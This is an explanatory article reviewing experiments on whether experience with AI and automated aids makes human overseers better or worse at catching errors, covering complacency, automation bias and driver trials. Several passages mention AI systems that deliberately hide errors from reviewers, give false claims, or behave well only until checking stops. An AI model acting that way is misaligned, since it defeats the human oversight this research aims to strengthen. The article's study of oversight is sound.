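# Does practice with an AI system make human overseers better or worse at catching its misbehaviour?

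## What does it mean for an overseer to get better or worse at catching errors?

Human oversight of an AI system means checking what the system produces or does and stepping in when it is wrong. The overseer might be a radiologist reading a scan that software has already marked up, a pilot watching an autopilot, or a programmer who approves the commands of a coding agent (an AI program that edits files and runs commands on its own). The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity and judges it by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. It also points out that oversight fails easily: overseers miss bad outputs, and some are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

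Overseers learn about a system largely by using it. They can learn which requests it handles badly and what a bad answer tends to look like. From the same use, they can also learn that it hardly ever fails, so most checking turns up nothing.

Figures on Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, fit both lessons. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let about 20% of sessions run with every action approved automatically. After roughly 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of 9% compared with 5% for beginners. They may have replaced step-by-step approval with looser monitoring and known when to cut in, or they may have stopped looking at most of the work and cut in only when trouble was obvious. We can't tell which from these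 figures, because they don't include the errors that users let through.

### What counts as practice

"Rehearsal" with an AI system can mean three things, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect.

Fault-free use is a stretch of work during which the user notices no errors by the system. It ends with the first failure, which is the first error the user notices. In practice that includes faults, the system makes errors while the trainee is working with it. These errors may arise on their own or be planted faults, which a trainer inserts deliberately to give the overseer practice or to test them. The trainee may also get feedback, which means someone tells them after each decision whether it was right. Instruction about faults is a warning, a lecture or a list of known weaknesses, and the trainee may never encounter a failure.

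For a driver whose new car steers itself on motorways, six months of uneventful commuting is fault-free use. An afternoon on a closed track where an instructor makes the automatic steering fail is practice that includes faults. Reading the manual's page about faded lane markings is instruction.

Whether use counts as fault-free depends on what the user notices, and this matters more for AI than for a steering system. If a chatbot gets ten facts wrong in a month and its user spots none of them, the user learns the same lesson as from a month without errors.

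### Ways of going wrong

An omission error is missing a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when a driver backs into a post because the parking sensor didn't beep. A commission error is following the system's advice even though it is wrong, as when a driver follows a navigation app the wrong way down a one-way street despite a sign forbidding the turn.

Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both. Their participants prescribed medicines with the help of computer alerts, some of them wrong, and the researchers compared the results with a control condition without alerts. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people working without it. Omission errors were somewhat more common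 than commission errors overall, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three kinds of scenario, an easy task with interruptions.

Two further terms describe possible causes of such errors. Automation bias is giving a system's advice more weight than the available evidence supports. Someone shows automation bias if they see black clouds but leave their umbrella at home because the weather app shows sunshine. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, repeats Mosier and colleagues' definition of it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Complacency is checking a system less than its real failure rate and the stakes call for. An office worker is complacent in this sense if, after reading more than a hundred good AI-drafted emails, they send the next one unread to the firm's largest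 client.

Complacency is the harder of the two to define. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that definitions generally share three parts: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. Some researchers infer complacency only when a person has missed an error. Merritt and colleagues object that this is somewhat circular, since it defines the cause partly by its assumed outcome. They describe another approach, comparing how often people check with how often they should. This seems better, though few workplaces could say what the proper rate is. It also means that checking less often is not a fault in itself. A person who checks every tenth output of a very reliable, low-stakes system may be checking often enough.

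Researchers disagree about whether practice cures any of this. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), traces both complacency and automation bias to where people direct their attention. It concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be overcome with simple practice". The word "simple" matters because more hours of fault-free use are very different from hours that include faults.

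### Ability and caution

An overseer who starts missing more errors may have become worse at telling good outputs from bad, or more reluctant to object. Signal detection theory separates the two. Psychologists developed it in the 1950s for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) sets out the calculations.

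Suppose a reviewer sees a stream of outputs, some faulty and some sound, and flags or passes each one. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. (The miss rate is just 1 − H, so it adds nothing new.)

The theory assumes that every item leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Faulty items arouse more of it on average, but the amounts vary, and some sound items look worse than some faulty ones. The reviewer flags whatever lies above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that faulty items arouse and the average for sound items, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. In symbols:

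d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. A reviewer with a positive c needs more evidence than a neutral judge would before flagging anything, and one with a negative c needs less.

Suppose a reviewer starts with H = 0.80 and F = 0.20, which gives a d′ of about 1.68 and a c of 0. Some months later, the hit rate has fallen to 0.60. The table shows two ways this could have happened, with counts for a batch of 1,000 outputs of which 100 are faulty.

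| | H | F | d′ | c | Faults caught, of 100 | Sound items flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.20 | about 1.68 | 0 | 80 | 180 |
| More cautious | 0.60 | 0.076 | about 1.68 | about 0.59 | 60 | about 68 |
| Less able | 0.60 | 0.20 | about 1.09 | about 0.29 | 60 | 180 |

A manager who counts only the faults that got through sees the same decline in both cases, from 20 misses to 40. The false alarms tell them apart. The cautious reviewer objects less to everything, sound items included, and can still distinguish good from bad as well as before. The less able reviewer raises as many false alarms as ever and catches fewer faults. (The value of c rises in that row too, although the reviewer treats sound items exactly as before. The formula counts from the midpoint between the two averages, and the midpoint moves when faulty items begin to look more like sound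 ones.)

Overall accuracy would badly mislead the manager here. The share of correct decisions starts at 80%. It falls to 78% for the less able reviewer but rises to about 89% for the cautious one, who misses twice as many faults as before but makes up for it by raising fewer objections to sound work. When faults are rare, a reviewer can improve this score by objecting less.

The two declines also call for different remedies. The cautious reviewer has kept the skill but needs a reason to use it, such as being told that faults are more common or more harmful than they have come to seem, getting feedback on missed faults, or having an easier way to raise doubts. If that works, the reviewer goes back to catching 80 faults with 180 false alarms. Under the same pressure, the less able reviewer would raise about 360 false alarms to catch 80 faults, wrongly flagging two in every five sound items.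 That person needs to relearn what faults look like, or to have more time or better information. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between noticing the relevant cues, which poor training, a bad interface or haste can impair, and interpreting them, which depends partly on prior beliefs and on the perceived consequences of errors and interventions.

Fault-free use could plausibly make users worse at catching errors in either of two ways. Users who come to expect no errors may want stronger evidence before believing there is one, which is a shift of criterion. They may also start skimming, which lowers their sensitivity because they gather less evidence.

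Practice can also change both quantities at once. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles that asked them to judge whether a particular theme was present among 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. Everyone did ten training puzzles with feedback and then ten without. Sensitivity rose in every group between the two halves. But people who saw the AI's recommendation, with or without an explanation, also came to accept a theme on less evidence. This did not happen to people who worked alone or to those who had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not protect against the shift. Twenty puzzles is little practice, and because feedback stopped when the second half began, practice may not explain the whole gain in sensitivity.

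A "hit" in that experiment was a correctly found theme, so the hit rate did not directly measure how well people caught the AI's errors. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice, which is roughly the reverse of how an overseer would use the terms. Hit rates from different studies can be compared only once it is clear what each study counted as a hit.

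The method has limits. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a floor effect. If people already raise almost no false alarms, the rate has no room to fall, and growing reluctance to raise alarms looks the same as lost ability. An overseer who approves nearly everything has this problem. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 also have no z value, so *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020) could not calculate d′ for individual volunteers and used group averages instead. For such cases, Wixted recommends a small correction or, preferably, a better-designed task with more trials.

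### Weak substitutes for a detection test

Organisations rarely know an overseer's hit rate. Trust ratings are easier to collect, and researchers usually use them instead. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They argue that trust ratings do not measure this, and that agreement with the AI doesn't either, because a person who accepts everything from an accurate system will usually be right without having judged anything.

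Individual experiments also show that trust ratings do not always match reliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared trust ratings with reliance on wrong AI predictions about food. The two were related when people had to identify the source of carbohydrates, but not for their overall decision. People can also notice that one advisor is better than another without acting on it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received no feedback relied on good and bad advisors alike, even though their ratings showed some awareness of which was which.

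Approval rates have a simpler defect, which is that they don't show whether users rejected the right prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. If three prompts in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would someone who rejected three in a hundred at random. A separate study could measure detection because it swapped a known dangerous command into each session, and testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands. Time spent is no better a guide. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the slowest group took 48.5 seconds per puzzle and the fastest took 28.9, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

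A fair test therefore needs errors that the experimenter knows about and the overseer doesn't. It also needs items without errors, because a reviewer who flags all 25 errors may be flagging everything. To attribute a miss to the AI system, the experimenter has to compare overseers with people who do the same task without it, as in the prescribing study.

Most experiments of this kind use unintended errors. A system that deliberately hid its errors could put them where reviewers seldom look, so detection rates for ordinary errors probably overstate how well people would catch hidden ones. People may also be unable to tell whether an error is deliberate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, models were instructed to make false claims, and participants who had learned to discount those models still could not say whether the cause was malice or an honest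 mistake.

The remaining difficulty is that errors may be too rare to measure a hit rate precisely. If a system errs once in a hundred outputs, a reviewer has to check about a thousand to meet ten errors, and a reviewer who catches eight of those ten could have a true hit rate anywhere from about a half to over nine in ten. Experimenters get round this by planting errors more densely than they would occur in real work. But people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), so such a test is likely to overstate the overseer's usual hit rate.

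## Does trouble-free use make people check less?

The classic evidence comes from a PC-based flight simulation in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. The simulation had three tasks on one screen: keeping a target centred with a joystick, moving fuel between tanks, and watching four gauges for pointers that had drifted off centre. An automatic monitor did the gauge task but missed some of the malfunctions, and the researchers measured how many of those misses people caught. Forty people took part across two experiments, each working four 30-minute sessions.

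*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the first of these experiments, which had 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The monitor caught 14 of them in every block for some participants and nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. After participants had practised by hand for ten minutes, the experimenters told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were now automated, but also that the monitor was not completely reliable and they had to catch whatever it missed. A green "OK" light stayed on during a miss, so participants could detect the fault only by looking at the pointer.

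The two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first block. In all eleven later blocks, people whose monitor alternated in reliability caught significantly more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate under constant reliability stayed low. In the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the monitor off, so participants had to detect all 16 malfunctions themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but still detected fewer than the other group, although the two groups had done equally well without the monitor at the start.

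The researchers had predicted that constancy would do harm, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that meeting it again in the same way reinforces the view. A monitor that keeps changing gives them less chance to settle into a fixed view. Several other explanations fit the results badly. Reaction times did not differ, so the alternating group did not gain accuracy by responding more slowly. It did no worse on the joystick or fuel tasks, so it was not neglecting them to watch the gauges. Everyone worked for the same length of time, so tiredness can't explain the gap either.

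More surprisingly, the constant monitor's reliability made no significant difference. People whose monitor missed seven malfunctions in every block did no better than people whose monitor missed two. Even the less reliable monitor might have seemed nearly perfect to someone who had stopped watching, because the computer corrected overlooked malfunctions after ten seconds, leaving no trace. There were also only about six people for each reliability schedule, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later ran a similar simulation with 120 non-pilots at three levels of reliability, and found more complacency when reliability was constant and high.

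In the second 1993 experiment, 16 people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught the monitor's failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. So people could see a drifting pointer, but they had trouble catching failures when other work competed for their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review by Parasuraman and Manzey, also finds that complacency generally occurs when people have competing tasks.

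### More hours of the same

Longer training did not clearly help people catch failures in the experiments that Singh, Singh and colleagues (2008) review in *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, which used the same kind of simulation. It should have helped if people miss failures because they don't know the task well enough. In one experiment, participants practised all three tasks by hand for either 30 or 60 minutes before the automation took over the gauges. The longer-trained group caught slightly more failures, but the difference was not significant, and detection fell as the sessions went on. Another experiment varied the amount of practice with the automation running and also found no effect on detection. In a third, telling participants how well they had performed did not help them catch failures either.

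An extra half-hour of training is short, so these results don't rule out a modest benefit from much longer training. But they suggest that unfamiliarity with the gauges was not the main problem.

Another experiment in the review had a different outcome. Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy kept the monitor's reliability at 87.5% throughout, but halfway through the second session they had some participants take over the gauges manually for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, those participants caught more of its failures. Ten minutes of manual work in the middle of the job apparently helped more than an extra 30 minutes beforehand, though this compares results from separate experiments. It may have helped by making people look at the gauges again after they had stopped, rather than by teaching them anything new.

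Real automation fails on far fewer than one in eight malfunctions. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested more realistic levels of reliability. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. People monitored much worse when the system was realistically reliable, and their performance declined as they gained experience with it. They also monitored worse when the displays were more demanding. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that appears to cover the same two studies, reports that people who expressed more trust in automation also monitored less well.

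This is the most direct laboratory support for the worry that fault-free use makes overseers worse, but it has two weaknesses. Each participant saw only one failure, so the results show what share of people noticed it but not how reliably any one person would notice failures. Boredom could also have lowered performance over the three sessions, even if nobody's view of the system changed.

More practice of the same kind did not improve detection in any of these experiments, and in Bailey and Scerbo's, detection declined as practice increased.

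### Looking without seeing

The automation in the flight simulation failed by missing things. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied an aid that failed by giving a wrong answer, and recorded what people looked at before accepting it.

In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve or sensor failed, an alarm went off, and the student had to identify the cause and order the right repair. Fourteen students worked without help. The other 42 had an aid that named the cause, and in some versions it also listed the necessary actions or carried them out. All had learned to diagnose the faults themselves and had passed a test on the procedures. The researchers warned the aided students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and told them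 to check each diagnosis before acting on it.

The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row over three 40-minute blocks. Its next diagnosis was wrong, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. It made no significant difference whether the aid only named the cause or also did the repair.

These students had mostly kept checking. The readings needed for a check stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers could see which ones each student had opened. Across the three blocks, students opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, with no significant decline. They cut back only on readings that were useful but not necessary. Their checks were somewhat less complete for complicated faults (91.1%) than for simple ones (97.6%), and the shortfall was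 largest among students whose aid carried out the repair. Up to this point, the students seem to have learned to check efficiently.

Yet 11 of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing", where people check the information but don't take it in.

Their evidence is the time spent on each reading. While the aid was right, the students who later caught its error spent about as long on each reading as those who missed it. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, while the others kept to their usual pace. If the others had noticed the conflict and decided to trust the aid anyway, they would probably have hesitated. The researchers also think it unlikely that these students misunderstood the readings, because they were well trained and the contradiction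 was unambiguous. In their second experiment, four of the five students who made the same mistake after a complete check could not correctly recall what they had just seen.

The slowing down probably resulted from noticing the conflict, so it isn't evidence that slower reading prevents errors. The earlier blocks are more worrying for anyone who manages overseers, because the students who would later catch the failure and those who would miss it were similar in how completely they checked and how long they spent on each reading. A log showing that a reviewer opened all the right documents would likewise not show whether that reviewer would catch a failure.

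However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the clean record, because all the aided students had the same run of correct diagnoses and the comparison group had no aid. Some students might have followed a wrong diagnosis even on the first fault of the day.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens et al., 2015) compared two kinds of first failure in a process-control simulation. After several trials with a flawless aid, some participants got wrong advice and others got none. Getting wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than getting no advice, which mainly slowed people down. This may be because a missing diagnosis is easy to notice and prompts people to make their own. When the automatic monitor in the flight simulation missed a malfunction, nothing alerted people to the miss, so they could notice it only by watching the pointer.

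### How a clean record could reduce checking

Manzey and colleagues propose that the decline in checking reinforces itself. When an overseer checks a result and finds it correct, they trust the system more and put a little less effort into the next check. If that result is also correct, the shortcut has saved time without causing harm, so the overseer is more likely to repeat it and to take bigger ones. The more reliable the system, the longer this can continue before an error interrupts it. Other researchers have called a similar process "learned carelessness".

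Parasuraman and Manzey's model explains how this could happen without any visible change in behaviour. In the model, people pay less attention, and how much less depends on the person, the situation (especially how much other work there is), and features of the system such as its reliability. They may then skip checks, but they may also do all the usual checks without properly attending to what they see, as with the 11 students who opened everything.

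The evidence that checking declines gradually is weaker than the evidence that people miss first failures. The students opened fewer optional readings over time, as the model predicts, but they kept opening the necessary ones. In the second experiment, participants who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept a wrong one than those who had seen five. Perhaps most of the decline happens early, within the first few correct results or even during training, when the aid was always right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found a large effect after about 20 minutes. However, Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring kept getting worse with experience, so the laboratory studies differ on how long the decline continues.

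### When checking less is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. Someone monitoring several things can't watch them all at once, and ought to look less often at the ones that rarely fail. Even a person who divided their attention perfectly would sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurred. This is a second reason not to infer complacency from a missed fault, in addition to the circularity that Merritt and colleagues pointed out.

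Suppose checking an AI-written document takes one minute and catches nine errors in ten, and a missed error takes three hours to repair. A check then saves an average of 162 minutes (0.9 × 180) when the document has an error, and nothing when it doesn't. Checking every document therefore saves time overall if more than about one in 162 has an error. The reader should check them all if one in 50 has an error, but is right to check less if only one in 500 does, because checking them all would then take more time than it saves.

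By a standard rule of thumb (Laplace's rule of succession), someone who starts with no idea of a system's error rate and then sees n correct results should put the chance that the next is wrong at 1/(n + 2), counting only results that were properly checked. After 18 correct results, this chance is one in 20, which is far too high to justify skipping the checks in the example. It takes about 160 correct results to reach the break-even point.

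The rule also assumes that future errors will come at the same rate as past ones. That may be reasonable for accidental errors, but the rule would be a poor guide to a system that behaved well only until people stopped checking.

Manzey and colleagues worked out in advance which readings each diagnosis required, so they could tell whether students were saving effort sensibly or being complacent. By that standard most students checked almost enough, so Moray and Inagaki's objection has some force. But it does not cover the 11 who looked at the readings without taking them in, because they did the whole check and got no information from it.

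An efficient overseer should check more when faults become more frequent or more serious, and so should watch a monitor that misses seven malfunctions in 16 more closely than one that misses two. In the 1992 experiment, people with the worse monitor caught no larger a share of the malfunctions it missed. Constant and alternating reliability also left the human the same average number of malfunctions to catch, so a strategy based only on the average failure rate should have produced equal detection, but detection differed. The participants may not have known the true rate, since overlooked malfunctions corrected themselves, but in that case they checked too rarely to learn how often they needed to check. The groups were small, and I would give these results little weight if the missed contradictions in the life-support study did not point the same way.

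### Drivers over several weeks

Laboratory sessions last only hours, so they can't show how monitoring changes when people use a system for months. Studies of partly automated cars are some of the few that cover a longer period. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) describes ten volunteers who borrowed a Volvo S90 fitted with cameras. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car centred in its lane. The driver was still responsible for watching the road in both modes.

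The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled a phone or other electronics, or took both hands off the wheel. This became more likely the longer people used Pilot Assist. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, a summary from IIHS, the US insurers' road-safety institute that ran the study, reports that drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged after a month as at the start. With cruise control alone, disengagement stayed at or below the level of manual driving, which makes it less likely that drivers were simply getting comfortable in a new car. However, drivers chose when to switch Pilot Assist on and may have saved it for easy stretches of road.

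In a follow-up, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) applied the same analysis to groups of ten, ten and nine people, with less consistent results. Two groups became less attentive with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight. The third was inattentive with it from the beginning. The researchers suggest that this group may have changed faster because it drove so much on the kind of road where the system works well.

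There are other possible reasons. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the follow-up, reports that software updates between groups made the automatic steering cut out less often and later made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent. The third group's introduction to the car had also stressed the benefits of the automation, while the other two heard more about its limits. With so few drivers and so many differences, the study can't show which of these mattered.

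These trials measured attention and did not test whether drivers would catch a failure. There is a little evidence on how quickly drivers respond. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis of autonomous-car tests in California in which reaction times rose with the distance travelled. The analysts took this as a sign of growing trust, but the correlation could also reflect changes in the cars or the roads.

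In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. If the car did not detect a driver's hand moving the wheel, it issued increasingly insistent alerts. If the driver ignored them all, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Over the month, drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, and they triggered more first alerts. But they also responded faster, so fewer alerts escalated, and lockouts became rarer.

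Practice had made these drivers better at avoiding the penalty. But the penalty depended on touching the wheel, so a driver could avoid it while paying less attention to the traffic. This fits Manzey and colleagues' claim that consequences shape how much people check. It also means that an overseer's quick response to prompts is poor evidence that they are watching for anything the prompts don't cover.

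## Does meeting failures in practice protect against later ones?

If a run of correct results makes people less attentive, seeing the system fail might make them more attentive. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this in three experiments with the life-support simulation described in the last section. In each experiment, some participants saw the simulation's diagnostic aid fail before the final test, while the others were only told that it could.

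In that simulation, five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, pressure, temperature and other cabin conditions within set ranges. When a part fails, the aid offers a diagnosis, which the participant can check by opening tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last few minutes. In one case, the nitrogen flow would have been normal if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. A repair takes 60 seconds, and the alarm clears only if the participant chose the right repair. Meanwhile, the participant also has to write down a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

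The aid can fail by raising no alarm, which invites an omission error, or by naming the wrong cause, which invites a commission error.

### Practice with wrong diagnoses

In the first experiment, some of the 24 participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses while they were learning to use it, and the rest got only the warning. According to *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but they didn't look at the system any more often while the aid was reporting no fault.

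It is much less clear that the practice prevented commission errors. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants in this experiment, or five of 24, followed a wrong diagnosis. These five had generally checked less than the others, so more checking ought to help. But five errors are too few to show whether the practice made a difference. With two groups of 12, a split at least as uneven as four to one would arise by chance about one time in three.

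### Practice with missed alarms

Bahner and colleagues then tested the other kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault. They recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one, who had ignored the procedure for detecting faults. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. For half the students, the aid detected all ten. For the other half it missed two, though every diagnosis it gave was correct. To make sure these students noticed the misses, the researchers had them record every fault and gave them feedback after each 20 minutes. Because they received feedback as well as experiencing failures, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

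The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the 10th, got the next two right, missed the 13th and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

| | Missed alarms in training | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 18.2% | 80% |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 18.2% | 22.2% |
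| Commission errors at the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The practice made a very large difference at the first missed alarm. The percentages fit eight students out of 10 and two out of 11. Two or three students seem to be missing from the warning-only figures, since that group should have had 12 members. With groups this small, the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but a gap this wide would rarely arise by chance.

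At the second missed alarm the gap had almost closed, because the students who had received only a warning had improved. They apparently learned about as much from one miss during the test as the others had from two in training. If the faults were evenly spaced, only about 20 minutes separated the two misses, so we can't tell how long that lesson would have lasted. The advantage of the training was that students learned the lesson before the test. In a hospital, unlike in a simulation, someone might be harmed if the first missed alarm goes unnoticed.

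It isn't clear how the practice worked. The students who had met missed alarms opened about a third more readings while the aid reported no fault, which gave them more chances to spot a fault. But when Bahner and colleagues compared students who caught the first missed alarm with those who didn't, they found no significant difference in how much the two groups had been looking beforehand. The sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. The practice may also have changed what students noticed in the readings as well as how many they opened.

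The same practice with missed alarms had no measurable effect on how thoroughly students checked diagnoses or on whether they followed a wrong one. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to verifying a diagnosis. When the wrong diagnosis came, 17 of the 23 students followed it, in almost equal numbers from each group. About 80% of these 17 hadn't opened all the readings they needed to check it, and the rest had. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked more thoroughly during the first nine faults, opening 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

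The comparison of commission errors is flawed because, by the 14th fault, the aid had also missed two faults for the students who had only been warned, so neither group was new to its failures. The figures on checking are better evidence because they come from the first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the test. Still, 74% of students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, even though it had by then missed at least two faults for every one of them.

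### Learning which part to distrust

Together, the two experiments suggest that people learned to distrust the function that had failed, not the whole aid. Wrong diagnoses in training made them check diagnoses, and missed alarms made them watch the system when there was no alarm. Neither effect carried over to the other kind of failure. For wrong diagnoses, the evidence that the effect didn't carry over comes from an exploratory analysis that Bahner and colleagues call hard to interpret. But they designed the second experiment to test the idea and predicted its results.

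They compare this to a distinction from research on simple warning systems between compliance, which means acting when the alarm goes off, and reliance, which means taking no precautions when it doesn't. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast mainly weakens compliance, while one that fails to go off during a kitchen fire mainly weakens reliance. Researchers disagree about how independent the two are. An earlier process-control study by Muir and Moray found that distrust spread from one function of a system to another.

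Bahner and colleagues see it as a good thing that people can tell a system's functions apart in this way. Someone whose trust matches the reliability of each function will check where checking is needed. But this also makes training harder, because the training has to include failures of every function. That is feasible for an aid that does little more than raise alarms and name causes. A chatbot can invent a source, misread a question, leave out a necessary warning or get a sum wrong, and these experiments can't show whether practice with one of these errors would help with the others. The experiments also simulated ordinary malfunctions, whereas a system that deliberately hid its errors could make them in places that no trainer had thought to include.

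In a later experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system. The automatic fault repair was fully reliable for some of them, sometimes misdiagnosed faults for others, and sometimes failed to detect faults for the rest. A week later, participants took a three-hour test that included both a wrong diagnosis and a missed fault.

People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. This agrees with the Berlin finding that missed alarms are poor preparation for bad advice. They may even be worse than no preparation. In such training, every diagnosis the aid gives is right, so a trainee could reasonably conclude that the only danger is a fault the aid fails to report. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did.

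The three kinds of training had given people different levels of trust in the system, but these differences disappeared during the test. Trust seems to have depended more on what the system was doing at the time than on what it had done a week before. The training could still have affected how people checked, because trust and checking don't always go together, as the third Berlin experiment found.

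### One early failure

The third experiment tested whether a single failure protects people against the next one, and whether a longer run of correct results between them makes a difference. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported it in *Misuse of automation* (2010), and Manzey and colleagues analysed it further in 2012.

The researchers taught engineering students to handle seven faults by hand in a session of about four hours. The next session included a 45-minute test, and only the 88 students who passed took part in the experiment. In the final session, the researchers introduced an aid that would carry out the whole repair once a student confirmed its diagnosis. The aid was always right during a short practice trial, but the researchers told students it wasn't perfect and they should always check before confirming.

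They then assigned the students at random to four groups of 22. For two of the groups, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All the groups then saw a run of correct diagnoses, either five in half an hour or 20 in two hours, followed by a wrong one. All the students had been told to expect two and a half hours of work, so they couldn't guess when the session would end. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

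| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |
| All students | 6 of 44 (13.6%) | 5 of 44 (11.4%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |

Overall, students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis were much less likely to follow another. This is the best evidence in the series that meeting a failure reduces commission errors, but it is only just statistically significant. If three of those 44 students had made the error instead of two, the difference would not have been significant at the 5% level.

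Almost all of the difference comes from the students who saw only five correct diagnoses in between. Those who had not met the early failure made six errors, and those who had made none. After 20 correct diagnoses, the counts were three without the early failure and two with it. The protection may have been fading by then, or it may have lasted but groups of 22 were too small to show it.

As the last section mentioned, students did no worse after the aid had made 20 correct diagnoses than after five. Those who had never seen it fail even made half as many errors after the longer run. This counts against the idea that each additional hour of fault-free use makes people more likely to miss the next error, at least over the first two hours, though a slower or weaker effect is still possible. The students in the longer runs also got an extra hour and a half of practice at the task, which could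 have offset some growth in complacency.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Manzey's review with Parasuraman, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The conflict is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, two students who had seen the aid fail still followed its next wrong diagnosis, so the early failure did not prevent all commission errors, though it may have made them rarer. Second, training that includes only missed alarms would look useless to anyone who measured its effect on commission errors.

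### Trust recovered while checking stayed high

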